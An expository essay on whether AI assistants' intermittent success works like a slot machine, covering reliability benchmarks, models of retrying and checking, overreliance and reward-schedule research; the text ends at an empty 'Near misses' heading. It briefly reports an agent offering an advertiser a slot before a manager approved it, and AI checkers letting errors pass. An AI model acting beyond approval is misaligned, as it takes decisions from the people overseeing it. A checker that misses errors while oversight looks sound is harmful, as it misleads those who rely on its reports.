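# Intermittent success in AI assistants and miscalibrated user trust

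## The slot-machine claim and what it would take to show it

AI assistants are programs that respond to requests in ordinary language. Nearly all of them now run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some assistants answer questions in a chat window, while others, called agents, carry out longer jobs such as repairing a program or working through an inbox. Both kinds succeed intermittently, meaning that they complete some requests and fail at others, and the user cannot tell beforehand which.

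Several programmers and writers compare using an AI assistant that succeeds intermittently to playing a slot machine. They argue that the uncertainty itself draws people back, and that people end up using and trusting assistants more than the tools' reliability warrants, where reliability is the share of a given kind of request that the assistant gets right. The comparison is hard to test as it stands because it combines a claim about habit with claims about what people believe and the errors they let through.

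### Why the same assistant succeeds and then fails

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore differ early on and end with different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most likely one.

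Turning the temperature down does not eliminate failures, though. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran identical prompts 100 times at each setting and found that about 5.5% of outputs failed at temperature zero, against 7.6% at temperature one. The prompts concerned safety and the models are now old, so these rates do not carry over to office work.

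Agents make many such draws in sequence and act on the results, so small differences are more likely to grow. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports that an agent operating a computer can complete a task once and fail it on the next try, even when the task and model are unchanged. Reliability depended on how the task was worded and on how the agent's behaviour varied from run to run.

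*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) measures this intermittency. It placed eleven models in a simulated organisation for a working day and ran each of 100 tasks three times. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort setting, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. It solved 84.0% at least once in three runs and 50.0% every time, so its result varied between runs on about a third of the tasks. In one of these, the agent plays a television programming director who has to displace an advertiser's show. It passed every check on one run, but on the other two it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it.

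The failures are also concentrated in some of the tasks. If every task had the same 68.2% chance of success, about 32% would be solved all three times and about 3% never. In fact, half were solved every time and 16% never. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 50 repeated tasks, where the share with varying results ranged from 18.0% to 46.0% depending on the model. For the model with the highest share, results on the typical task hardly changed between repeats, while results on a minority of tasks varied widely. The amount of inconsistency was also hard to measure, since the same model in the same configuration had varied on only 25.3% of the 87 tasks from which the 50 were taken.

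AI assistants' failures are often clustered in ways users can't see, which makes them harder to live with. The usual word for this is jaggedness, meaning uneven reliability across tasks that look alike, or equally hard, to the user. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote elementary questions in families of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. But when each model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the average fell to 85.8% of families. Human testers working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original versions right, so users are probably surprised more by where the models' errors fall than by how many there are.

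Both teams kept only tasks that at least one model had failed, so their figures will overstate how often an ordinary request goes wrong.

Answer quality also varied with wording in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), where another model scored the answers to 12,000 instructions, each rewritten in ten ways. Some of the rewrites changed little beyond tone or spelling.

Some changes are ones users never see. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because Google had retired it and was routing its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anyone who had spent weeks learning what the old model was good at now had to learn a different one. Safeguards also change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists, among successive releases of the model, an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that made them flag fewer harmless requests.

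Current scores for hard professional work are much lower than those for counting mugs. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI-written change into the code. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A change that fails a blocking criterion gets zero, and any other change earns a weighted total of points. The score therefore combines how often the work is acceptable with how good it is, and 49.1% does not mean that the model succeeds about half the time. Paying for more effort does not reliably raise the score either. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 a task and scored lower than it did one setting down.

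### What the slot-machine claim says

Rachel Thomas, who works at an AI company and uses AI daily, made a careful version of the slot-machine comparison in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026). Vibe coding means generating large amounts of complex code with AI, often without intending for a human to read it. Thomas starts with the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's concept of flow, which is full absorption in an activity that matches one's skill and gives clear clues about how well one is doing. Gambling researchers use "dark flow" for absorption that lacks these qualities, and Thomas thinks vibe coding often produces it.

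One reason is unclear feedback. People may find out only weeks or months later that the code has hidden bugs or that they cannot make a simple change to it. Another is a false sense of control, because the programmer chooses among options the model presents, and these can differ a good deal from the ones the programmer would have come up with alone. Thomas also argues that the output feels like a win when it is not. Code piles up and the agent looks busy, much as a slot machine plays a jingle for a payout smaller than the bet.

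Thomas relies mainly on the developer Armin Ronacher, who described two months of excessive prompting and tools that felt great to build but then went largely unused. Thomas also cites a study by the evaluation group METR in which developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. This evidence is suggestive, but none of it isolates the effect of unpredictability, and Thomas does not mention the research on reward schedules that people usually have in mind when they bring up slot machines.

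Other writers base the comparison directly on unpredictability. Wentland, in *Your coding agent is a slot machine*, calls the phrase a "behavioral metaphor" and disclaims any clinical diagnosis. The blog post *Just one more prompt* makes the stronger claim that the psychology is the same, because coding agents combine unpredictable rewards with a cycle of about thirty seconds between idea and result.

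These two versions differ in what the user notices, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The argument from unpredictable rewards needs a user who notices that some attempts succeed and others do not. Thomas's user often fails to notice, because the bad output feels good at the time. If every output feels like a win, the user experiences a steady reward and discovers only much later that the quality varied unpredictably. Both versions could still be true of different people, or of the same person on different jobs.

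### Three links

Spelled out, the route from intermittent success to misplaced trust has three links:

1. Unpredictable success makes people return to the assistant.
2. Returning raises their trust in it.
3. Raised trust makes them accept its errors.

Each link needs its own evidence. The gambling literature, for instance, is relevant only to whether people return. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the research on reward schedules as being about a subject who wants an outcome and has some control over how much effort to invest. A gambler can keep playing for hours without believing that the machine is generous, and a slot machine produces no false output for the gambler to accept.

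Even where people do return, they may do so because retrying works rather than because uncertainty draws them back. In the results of Barres and colleagues, the best agent failed roughly 32% of tasks on a single run and 16% on all three, so about half of the tasks that go wrong the first time come right within two more tries. A user who can recognise a good result and loses little from a failed attempt has a sensible reason to try again, although in a real office the failed attempt may already have emailed a customer. To support the slot-machine claim, people would have to persist more than the odds of success justify, or at least more than they would with an equally good tool whose failures they could foresee. Unpredictable failures could also have the opposite effect. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, points out that people may avoid a tool that is valuable on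 some of their tasks because they fear a rare, catastrophic failure.

The step from returning to an assistant to trusting it looks even weaker. Each return brings more chances to see the assistant fail, and a person who has watched it fail thirty times might reasonably think less of it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) assumes this when it says that inconsistent approvals or denials "erode user trust". The paper is about metrics and involved no users, but its assumption is at least as plausible as the slot-machine account. Observational data will not easily settle whether returning builds trust, because people can also use an assistant more because they already trust it.

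People may accept an assistant's errors for reasons other than trust, because their opinion of a tool is separate from how they use it. Someone with a low opinion of an assistant may still paste in its answer because a deadline is an hour away.

Someone could also establish every link in the chain and still show very little about the overall effect. Suppose each of the three steps had a modest standardised effect of 0.3, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in the cause goes with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in the effect. If unpredictability influences accepted errors only through this chain, its effect on them is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, which few experiments could detect.

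### Persistence, reliance, trust and calibration

Casual versions of the claim conflate persistence, reliance, and trust, which researchers measure separately. Persistence is continuing to use or retry a tool after it has failed. Reliance is acting on an output, and researchers measure it by how often people adopt an answer or fail to check it. Trust is a belief about how dependable the assistant is, and researchers usually measure it with a rating scale.

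Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the tool's reliability. If an assistant gets 70% of one kind of request right, a user who expects 70% has calibrated trust, while one who expects 95% trusts it too much. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, or checking less than the error rate warrants. How much checking is warranted also depends on the stakes. A 3% error rate may be fine for a list of restaurant names but unacceptable for drug doses.

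Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, gets a broken patch, and keeps retrying. The developer reads each change and runs the tests, and accepts only the tenth patch. This persistence may well waste an afternoon, but it is not overreliance, because the developer accepted nothing without checking. The developer's trust in the agent may be low and quite accurate. A colleague who asks once, pastes in the first answer unread and never opens the tool again is overreliant without being persistent. Using prompts per day to measure overreliance would therefore identify the wrong person.

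### The comparison that would test it

A proper test holds average reliability fixed and varies only whether users can foresee the failures. For example, two assistants could each get 70 of 100 requests right. One fails on every request of a recognisable kind, such as date conversions, and on nothing else. The other fails on 30 requests at random. Speed and price are the same, wrong answers sound equally confident, and users find out about mistakes equally soon. The experimenter randomly assigns people to one assistant and gives everyone the same requests and some time to learn the tool. The experimenter then records how often people retry or come back, how they rate the assistant and how many wrong answers they accept.

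Holding average performance constant matters because, in practice, better performance and consistency tend to occur together. Xie and colleagues found that instructions with higher average scores also varied less across rewordings, with the variation accounting for about 70% of the differences in average score. Part of this relationship is probably arithmetic, since scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary. Even so, comparing an erratic commercial assistant with a steady one mostly means comparing a worse assistant with a better one.

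A first version of the experiment should also assign the requests rather than let people choose which to hand over, because free choice would undo the equal averages. Gans uses the image of a bridge with short, safe spans and long, dangerous ones. A walker who can see the supports can benefit from the bridge by crossing only the short spans, while a blind walker would be right to refuse it. Similarly, users of the predictable assistant would soon stop asking it about dates, and the answers they received would then be right nearly every time.

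If the slot-machine claim is right, users of the unpredictable assistant will come back more, trust it more and accept more of its errors, and they will accept those extra errors because of the extra trust. If they give up sooner or rate it lower, the claim fails at that step.

Users of the unpredictable assistant might also, and perhaps probably would, accept more errors without returning to it more often or trusting it more. Suppose that each user has time to check 30 of 100 answers. With the predictable assistant, a user who has learned the pattern checks the 30 answers about dates and catches all 30 errors. With the unpredictable one, a user who checks 30 answers at random catches 9 errors on average and misses 21. Both users may believe, correctly, that their assistant is right 70% of the time, but the second doesn't know which answers to check. This harm would come from intermittent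 success, but it would not resemble gambling, and curing people of a compulsion to prompt would not reduce it.

The basic comparison therefore needs three additions. To learn whether returning raises trust, an experimenter has to set the number of uses rather than let people choose it. To learn whether trust makes people accept errors, the experimenter has to vary trust separately, for example by describing the same assistant as more accurate to one group than to another. To test Thomas's version, the experimenter has to vary the timing of outcome feedback, which tells people after a decision whether the assistant's answer was correct. If Thomas is right, people who get this feedback late should think better of the assistant, and of their own work with it, than people who get it at once, even when the assistant is equally good for both groups.

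## What formal models predict

The slot-machine claim holds only if people persist more than the odds justify, so testing it requires a baseline. Formal models provide one by predicting what a user with no bias and no taste for gambling would do.

### When to give up

Suppose an assistant fails at a task and the user considers two explanations. Either the assistant succeeds at the task at its usual rate, p, and this failure was bad luck, or it cannot do the task at all. Before the first attempt, the user thought both were equally likely.

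If the assistant can do the task, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k. If it cannot, the chance is 1. Bayes' rule weights each explanation by how strongly it predicted what happened, so after k failures the probability that the assistant can do the task is

(1 − p)^k ÷ [(1 − p)^k + 1]

This drops below 5% when (1 − p)^k is less than 1/19, which takes 2 failures if p = 0.9, 9 if p = 0.3, and 28 if p = 0.1. Users of a poor assistant should stay hopeful for longer because they expect failures from it.

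Economists have long studied such choices as bandit problems, in which someone can take a safe option or keep trying an uncertain one. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) describes one family of models in which belief moves in a single direction as long as no payoff arrives. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players switch permanently to the safe option after enough failed tries. Similar reasoning may explain the partial reinforcement extinction effect, in which behaviour that was rewarded intermittently lasts longer after rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. According to *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, occasional rewards make the period after rewards stop harder to distinguish from the period before.

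In this calculation, a user who trusts the assistant less should persist longer, which fits poorly with the slot-machine claim that persistence and trust rise together. A user who thinks the assistant succeeds 90% of the time should give up on the task after 2 failures, while one who thinks it succeeds 30% of the time should give up only after 9.

Another attempt is worth making only if the chance that it succeeds, multiplied by the time success would save, exceeds the time the attempt takes. If each attempt takes a minute and success saves 30 minutes, the chance of success must be greater than 1 in 30.

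| Usual success rate | Failures before belief falls below 5% | Failures before retrying stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 9 | 6 |
| 10% | 28 | 7 |

The user of the 10% assistant should stop after 7 failures, even though they still see a 32% chance that it can do the task. If success would save only 15 minutes, they should not try the assistant at all.

All this assumes that the user knows p, but users of an uneven assistant often don't. Someone who considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely should, after k failures, put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/(k + 2). With 30 minutes at stake, that person would be right to continue through 28 failures. Half an hour of failed prompting can therefore be reasonable for someone who doesn't know the odds, even if it looks compulsive. A researcher would need to know what the user believed about the odds and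 what success was worth before calling it excessive.

The assumption that a task is either impossible or doable at a steady rate is crude but has some support. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines how well repeated attempts work on 128 mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once. The rates measured for each problem imply 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. For a problem drawn from that set, a user should start by assuming a probability of about one third that the model cannot solve it.

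Users also reword their requests between attempts. Because wording affects reliability, a failure with one phrasing is weaker evidence about the next phrasing than assumed in the calculation, which is another reason for patience.

### Retrying until something passes

The user so far has recognised success on sight. More often there is some imperfect check, such as running a few tests or reading the answer through. Let the check catch a share d of wrong outputs and pass every correct one. An attempt then produces a correct output that passes, with probability p, or a wrong output that passes, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Anything else sends the user back to try again. A rejected attempt leaves the odds for the next one unchanged, so the probability that the output the user finally accepts is wrong is

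(1 − p)(1 − d) ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

If a check catches 80% of failures, about 32% of accepted outputs are wrong when p = 0.3 and about 2% when p = 0.9. Iyengar derives a more general formula that also covers checks that reject some correct outputs. If the check also rejected a fifth of correct outputs, the 32% would rise to 37%.

Suppose a user of the 30% assistant tries once and does the job by hand if the output fails the check. This user accepts a correct output on 30% of tasks, accepts a wrong one on 14%, and does the remaining 56% by hand. A user who retries until an output passes accepts a correct one on 68% of tasks and a wrong one on 32%. Retrying replaces the work done by hand with accepted outputs, in the same ratio of correct to wrong. With the 90% assistant, retrying raises accepted errors only from 2.0% to 2.2% of tasks. Persistence can therefore more than double the number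 of accepted errors without any change in trust.

Outputs that pass the check are even less reliable when some tasks are impossible for the assistant, because every output that passes on those tasks is wrong. The user from the previous calculation, with p = 0.3, starts at even odds that the assistant can do the task and gives up after 9 rejections. If the assistant cannot do it, there is an 87% chance that a wrong answer passes the check before the user gives up. A pass after many rejections comes as a relief, but the user has more reason to doubt it than an early one. An output that passes on the first attempt is wrong 53% of the time, and one that passes on the sixth is wrong 82% of the time.

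Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same thing in code. They had models attempt programming problems up to 200 times, stopped at the first solution that passed a standard set of tests, and then ran a much more thorough set to check whether it was correct. A correct solution earned one point, and a wrong one that had passed lost between zero and eight. Even with no penalty for extra computing, the best limit on attempts was often below ten and sometimes below five, because false passes tended to be common on problems that needed many attempts. For weak models with a high penalty for errors, the best number of attempts was zero. The models are old, but the argument does not depend on which model is used.

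The value of d does depend on the model. Iyengar found on three programming benchmarks that tests missed a larger share of the wrong answers when the model was more capable. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points to a similar problem with human inspectors, who miss rare faults disproportionately often. If the check caught only half of the 90% assistant's errors, about 5% of accepted outputs would be wrong instead of 2%. That is still far below the weaker assistant's 32%, so the better model is still safer to retry with, though by a smaller margin than a fixed d suggests.

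Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly warns that when one AI checks another that shares its weaknesses, measured oversight looks stable while actual errors increase.

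### When variability helps

Variability is not always bad for the user. Two assistants can each get half of their requests right in different ways. A patterned assistant always succeeds on one recognisable half and always fails on the other, while an erratic one has an even chance on every attempt at every request. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100, an accepted wrong answer is worth −100, and no answer is worth 0. Users of the patterned assistant hand over only the half it can do, so they average 50 across all requests.

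If checking answers is free and perfectly accurate, users of the erratic assistant retry until they succeed and get 100 every time, twice what users of the patterned assistant get. They need two attempts on average, so if each check reduces the payoff by 10, they are left with 80. At 25 per check, the advantage disappears. It also disappears at 10 per check if the check misses a fifth of the wrong answers, because one in six accepted answers is then wrong. With no check, the erratic assistant is worth nothing, while the patterned one is still worth 50.

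A programmer with a fast and thorough test suite may benefit from an assistant that varies from run to run, but a lawyer who has to read every cited case would usually be better off with one whose failures follow a pattern. Banning retries would be a bad rule where checking is quick and accurate.

Real assistants have both consistent and erratic failures, as Iyengar's 61% figure shows. Retrying deals with the erratic failures, but users need to know where the consistent ones occur.

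### Gans's model of jagged intelligence

Gans models failures that recur on the same tasks. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer varies along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path that is harder to predict farther from a known point. The assistant has the right answers at scattered "knowledge points" and interpolates between them, estimating each answer from the nearest point on either side. For a task at distances a and b from those points, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). This error is zero at the knowledge points, greatest in the middle of the gap, and averages one sixth of the gap's length.

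In Gans's bridge analogy, the spans represent gaps between knowledge points and alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this difference the inspection paradox. When knowledge points fall at random, the average gap that users experience is twice the simple average. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. Similarly, with a better model, errors are smaller everywhere but no more evenly spread.

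A blind user, who cannot tell reliable tasks from unreliable ones, must adopt the assistant for every task or none. The payoff from relying on it for a task is 1 − (expected squared error)/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error and is low when mistakes are serious. The expected squared error averages 1/(3λ), where λ is the number of knowledge points per unit of line, so a blind user should adopt only if q ≥ 1/(3λ). In the bridge example, someone who can accept an average span of up to 6 metres should refuse to cross, even though the engineer's figure of 5 is within that limit.

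At this threshold, blind use is worth nothing on average. By Gans's formulas, a user at the same threshold who could see how reliable the assistant is on each task would rely on it for about three-fifths of tasks and gain, averaged over all tasks, about a third of the value of a flawless answer. A blind user just below the threshold misses nearly all of that gain. In the model, then, users run into failures more often than average scores would suggest, and may then use the assistant too little. The slot-machine claim holds only if unpredictable failure makes people use the assistant more.

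Gans derives a minimum rate at which users learn where an assistant is reliable if they always test the kind of task they are least sure about. After t tests, their greatest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to γ/t, where γ measures how much t tests could reveal about the map of reliability and grows faster when the map is rough or has many dimensions. For one very rough kind of map with a single dimension, halving that bound takes about four times as many tests. With five dimensions, such as topic, length, format, wording and choice of tools, it takes about 64 times as many. The paper calls this result a speed limit, which is a little strong because the theorem does not prove that nobody could learn faster. Still, the conclusion that open-ended work is much harder to map than a narrow routine seems right.

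Most people don't test an assistant systematically. They use it for tasks where it has worked before, so they don't find out when it gets better at others. Gans calls this an abstention trap. Underuse then sustains itself until something prompts them to try the assistant on those other tasks.

The prediction of underuse depends on who decides and what they know. Later in the paper, Gans considers an organisation that adopts an assistant based on benchmark averages. When knowledge points fall at random, benchmarks that weight every gap equally make the assistant look twice as reliable as workers find it. Within some range, the organisation therefore adopts a tool that does more harm than good when used blindly. Workers may also delegate too much because delegation spares them effort while the organisation bears the consequences of errors. People overuse the unpredictable tool because of a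 misleading average in the first case and a misaligned incentive in the second, not because its unpredictability attracts them.

The model assumes that failures depend only on the task, so retrying the same request achieves nothing, which is false of current assistants. It also assumes that updates never make any task worse, but real updates can move the failures around and leave users with outdated beliefs about where the assistant fails. Its most important assumption is that tasks arrive evenly along the line. People may well ask mostly about common subjects, which training data cover densely. If 80% of the walking took place on the short spans, the average span underfoot would be 3.2 metres, well below the engineer's average of 5. The geometry alone therefore cannot show whether users meet more failures than a benchmark suggests, and answering that requires data on what they ask.

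### How a user's estimate goes wrong

Gans's blind user knows the assistant's average reliability. Real users have to estimate it from experience, and they miss some errors. If they count every missed error as a success, an assistant that is right 70% of the time will seem right 85% of the time to users who notice half of its errors. More use makes them more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

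This is the strongest theoretical argument that returning to an assistant raises trust in it. But trust rises because users miss errors, and a perfectly predictable assistant would inflate it just as much if they missed its errors too. Unpredictability may contribute indirectly by making errors harder to find, since a user who has spotted a pattern in them knows where to look for more.

Memory can push the estimate in either direction. If each failure that users notice counts half as much as a success, a 70% assistant seems right 82% of the time. If each counts double, because failures are vivid and annoying, the figure is 54%. If users also miss half of the failures but double-weight the ones they notice, the estimate is 74%, which is close to the truth only because the two errors nearly cancel. A well-calibrated rating therefore does not show that the user has learned well.

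In theory, overestimating an assistant's reliability leads people to accept errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to check a draft. If there is an error, finding it takes 5 minutes on average and repairing it takes 10, while missing it takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate checks just long enough to bring the share of drafts that go out with an error down to 0.85%, whatever the assistant's error rate. A better assistant saves this worker time but does not reduce the errors that get through until its own error rate falls below the threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that it has done so would take 352 checked drafts in a row without an error.

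Suppose the worker believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are. If the assistant is bad enough that this worker still checks a little, they spend about 12 fewer minutes checking each draft and miss ten times as many errors. Including the later losses from those errors, the worker is 33.5 minutes worse off per draft. The exact figures depend on how the chance of finding an error grows with checking time. However it grows, a worker who overestimates the assistant's reliability never checks longer or misses fewer errors than one who judges it correctly.

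Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo gave it a rate ten times too low, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. We can't draw direct conclusions about people from this test, but nothing else changed, so the false belief about the error rate was enough to make this reviewer accept errors.

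Users can also accept too many errors when their beliefs about the AI are accurate. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who know exactly how reliable the AI is and choose whether to do a task themselves, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the paper's example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Workers who are poor at spotting errors may delegate without checking to save effort, even though their employer would prefer that they do the task by hand. A small difference in checking ability can abruptly change which option a worker chooses. More workers delegate without checking when they are short of time or when they overestimate the AI's reliability by as little as five percentage points. Underestimating it reduces the harm but also some of the benefit.

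*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 agents who influence one another and repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI answer unchecked or verify it. Verifying shows an agent how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives weaker and overly favourable evidence. With a poor AI and hard tasks, agents who learned from their neighbours' results but were under no pressure to copy their behaviour verified 29% of the time. Biswas also ran versions in which unchecked use became more appealing as more of an agent's neighbours did it. At the strongest setting, verification fell to 0.2%, and overreliance, measured as unchecked use weighted by how wrong the answers were, rose from 0.30 to 0.52.

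Trust explains little of this overreliance. In the version without neighbours, agents with a good AI and easy tasks ended with trust of 0.90 and overreliance of 0.03, while those with a poor AI and hard tasks ended with 0.50 and 0.28. The second group suffered more from the AI's errors despite trusting it less, partly because they were not very good at the tasks themselves.

Biswas also compared remedies. Letting agents see others verify raised verification to 100%, and weakening the influence of unchecked use raised it to 17%. Making verification easier raised it only from 4% to 12% and did not reduce the agents' losses relative to their best available choices. This seems to conflict with Lijo's model, in which easier checking lets fewer errors through, but the worker in that model has no colleagues to copy. The ranking of remedies is less informative than it looks because Biswas set the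 pull of visible verification at more than three times the pull towards unchecked use. A weaker setting gave only a partial recovery.

The collapse follows from an assumption, because Biswas built the appeal of copying neighbours into the agents' preferences and did not fit its strength to data. The model also assumes that unchecked use leaves agents with a favourable impression of the AI, but this had only a modest effect. Trust in a poor AI ended at 0.53 without verified feedback and 0.50 with it. No agent in the simulation finds an unpredictable answer more rewarding than a predictable one, so overreliance on this scale can arise without the attraction to unpredictable rewards associated with slot machines.

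## Reward schedules and slot-machine design

Since the 1930s, psychologists have run experiments on whether unpredictable rewards have an attraction of their own, at first with reflexes and laboratory animals and later with simulated slot machines. Most of these experiments concern persistence, but some also show people forming false beliefs about how often they succeed.

### Which schedule a slot machine uses

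A schedule of reinforcement is a rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner described the main kinds in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957). A fixed-ratio schedule rewards, say, every fifth response. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number of responses needed for a reward varies around an average, and the experimenter usually sets those numbers in advance. A random-ratio schedule gives every response the same chance of a reward, whatever happened before it. In an example from *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders*, each response on a "random-ratio 20" schedule has a 5% chance of a reward.

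The difference between variable-ratio and random-ratio schedules affects how to interpret a run of failures. Suppose that both reward one response in five on average. If the variable-ratio list of required response counts contains each number from 1 to 9 equally often, the chance of a reward is 1 in 9 on the first response and 1 in 5 after four failures. After eight failures, the next response is certain to earn a reward. On the random-ratio schedule, the chance stays at 1 in 5 after any number of failures, and about one wait in ten lasts longer than ten responses.

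Slot machines use random-ratio schedules, although people often say they use variable-ratio ones. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) explains that a modern machine runs through about 4.3 billion numbers at roughly 1,000 a second, and the number it has reached when the player bets decides where the reels stop. Earlier losses therefore have no effect on the next spin. According to *The Player and The Machine* (Graydon, 2017), however, players often believe that a series of losses makes them "due" for a win, which would be sensible on many variable-ratio schedules.

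Retrying a request with an AI assistant fits neither schedule, because each failure lowers the odds for the next attempt. In the previous section's example of a 30% assistant, the chance of success falls from 15% on the first attempt to about 1% after nine failures. A user who feels due for a success after nine failures makes a worse mistake than the gambler.

There is little evidence that variable and random schedules affect behaviour differently. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) reports that one comparison in gambling found no difference between them, although later researchers identified weaknesses in that comparison. It also cites an animal experiment by Crossman, Bonem and Phelps (1987), which found no difference among fixed, variable and random ratios. That result counts against the slot-machine claim, since a fixed ratio is perfectly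 predictable. More recent studies suggest that random ratios produce more persistence than fixed ones, especially when rewards are very rare, but few people would use an assistant that succeeded so rarely.

Reward schedules can still affect behaviour. *Interval* schedules, for example, reward the first response after some time has passed, and *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* notes that they produce different behaviour from ratio schedules even when the chance of a reward per response is the same. But the slot-machine claim depends on a difference between predictable and unpredictable rewards at the same average rate, and the evidence for that difference is weak.

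### Playing on after the wins stop

James and colleagues tested persistence by recruiting 122 people from the University of Nottingham to play a simulated three-reel slot machine. On each trial, participants could bet 3 pence or skip. Matching reels paid 20 pence on average. The researchers randomly assigned people to a machine that paid out on 70% or 30% of trials, and to a gap of 3 or 10 seconds between trials. Once a participant had won more than £10, the machine stopped paying without warning, and the researchers counted how many of the next 50 trials the person still bet on.

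The table gives the averages that their regression model implies for a person with typical impulsivity and depression scores.

| Win rate before wins stopped | Gap between trials | Bets in the 50 trials without wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 seconds | 26 |
| 30% | 3 seconds | 19 |
| 70% | 10 seconds | 6 |
| 70% | 3 seconds | 8 |

People who played at the lower win rate kept betting for much longer during extinction, the period in which a behaviour fades because it no longer earns rewards. This is a version of the partial reinforcement extinction effect, although both machines paid out intermittently and no group won every time. More impulsive people also kept betting for longer.

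The pattern was the opposite while the machines were still paying. The model implies that people bet on about 91% of trials with the 70% machine and 79% with the 30% machine. Current assistants' success rates are often closer to that of the 70% machine. The best agent in the simulated office of Barres and colleagues completed 68.2% of tasks on a single run, whereas a mechanical three-reel slot machine pays on about 9% of spins, according to James and colleagues. If the result carried over to AI, people would use a fairly reliable assistant more than a poor one while it worked, and would abandon it sooner if it stopped working.

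The experiment also does not isolate unpredictability, because the two machines were equally unpredictable. Someone guessing each outcome could be right at most 70% of the time on either machine, by always guessing "win" on one and "loss" on the other. The large difference in persistence must therefore come from something else.

In the formal model from the previous section, a player with no bias gives up once their belief that the machine still pays falls below some level. Whatever that level is, the player should hold out about 3.4 times as long on a 30% machine as on a 70% one. Participants held out about 3 times as long, averaged over the two gaps. They may simply have needed more losses to notice that anything had changed.

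That explanation does not account for the effect of the gap, because waiting 10 seconds instead of 3 reveals nothing about the odds. The gap's effect was much smaller and appeared only on the 30% machine. It also depends partly on James and colleagues' decision to exclude three people from the group with the 30% machine and the long gap because they had stopped almost as soon as they reached £10. If the groups were equal in size, including those three would lower that group's average from 26 bets to between 23 and 24.

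The groups also differed in how much they had played. Given the game's payoffs, reaching £10 took about 256 bets on the 30% machine and 76 on the 70% machine. Longer practice could have strengthened the habit or bored people, and the experiment cannot separate either effect from that of the win rate.

Afterwards, the participants did a separate judgement task in which they decided 100 times whether to give an imaginary drug to a patient and saw at once whether the patient improved. Patients improved 80% of the time whether or not they got the drug. Participants overestimated the drug's effect, but their ratings became better calibrated as the task went on. Neither the win rate nor the gap on the slot machine had any detectable effect on these ratings. The drug task didn't measure what people believed about the slot machine itself, but the results don't support the idea that playing on a lean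 schedule distorts judgement more generally.

Another complication arises when the same person or animal experiences more than one schedule. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, compare two such experiments. In Kruse and Overmier's, rats learned to press different levers after different signals. Correct presses always brought food on one lever and did so half the time on the other, and the rats showed the usual effect. In Svartdal's, people answered a sequence of button presses with its opposite, and a coloured light signalled how often a right answer would earn the feedback "correct". The effect reversed in this experiment, and people persisted longer with the response that had been rewarded more consistently.

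Lowe and colleagues built a neural model that reproduces both results, but they describe the contradiction as the most important problem for theories of the effect. The contradiction matters here because someone who uses an assistant for emails, code and legal research experiences several success rates at once. Experiments that give each person a single machine may not predict even the direction of the effect for that user.

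### Near misses

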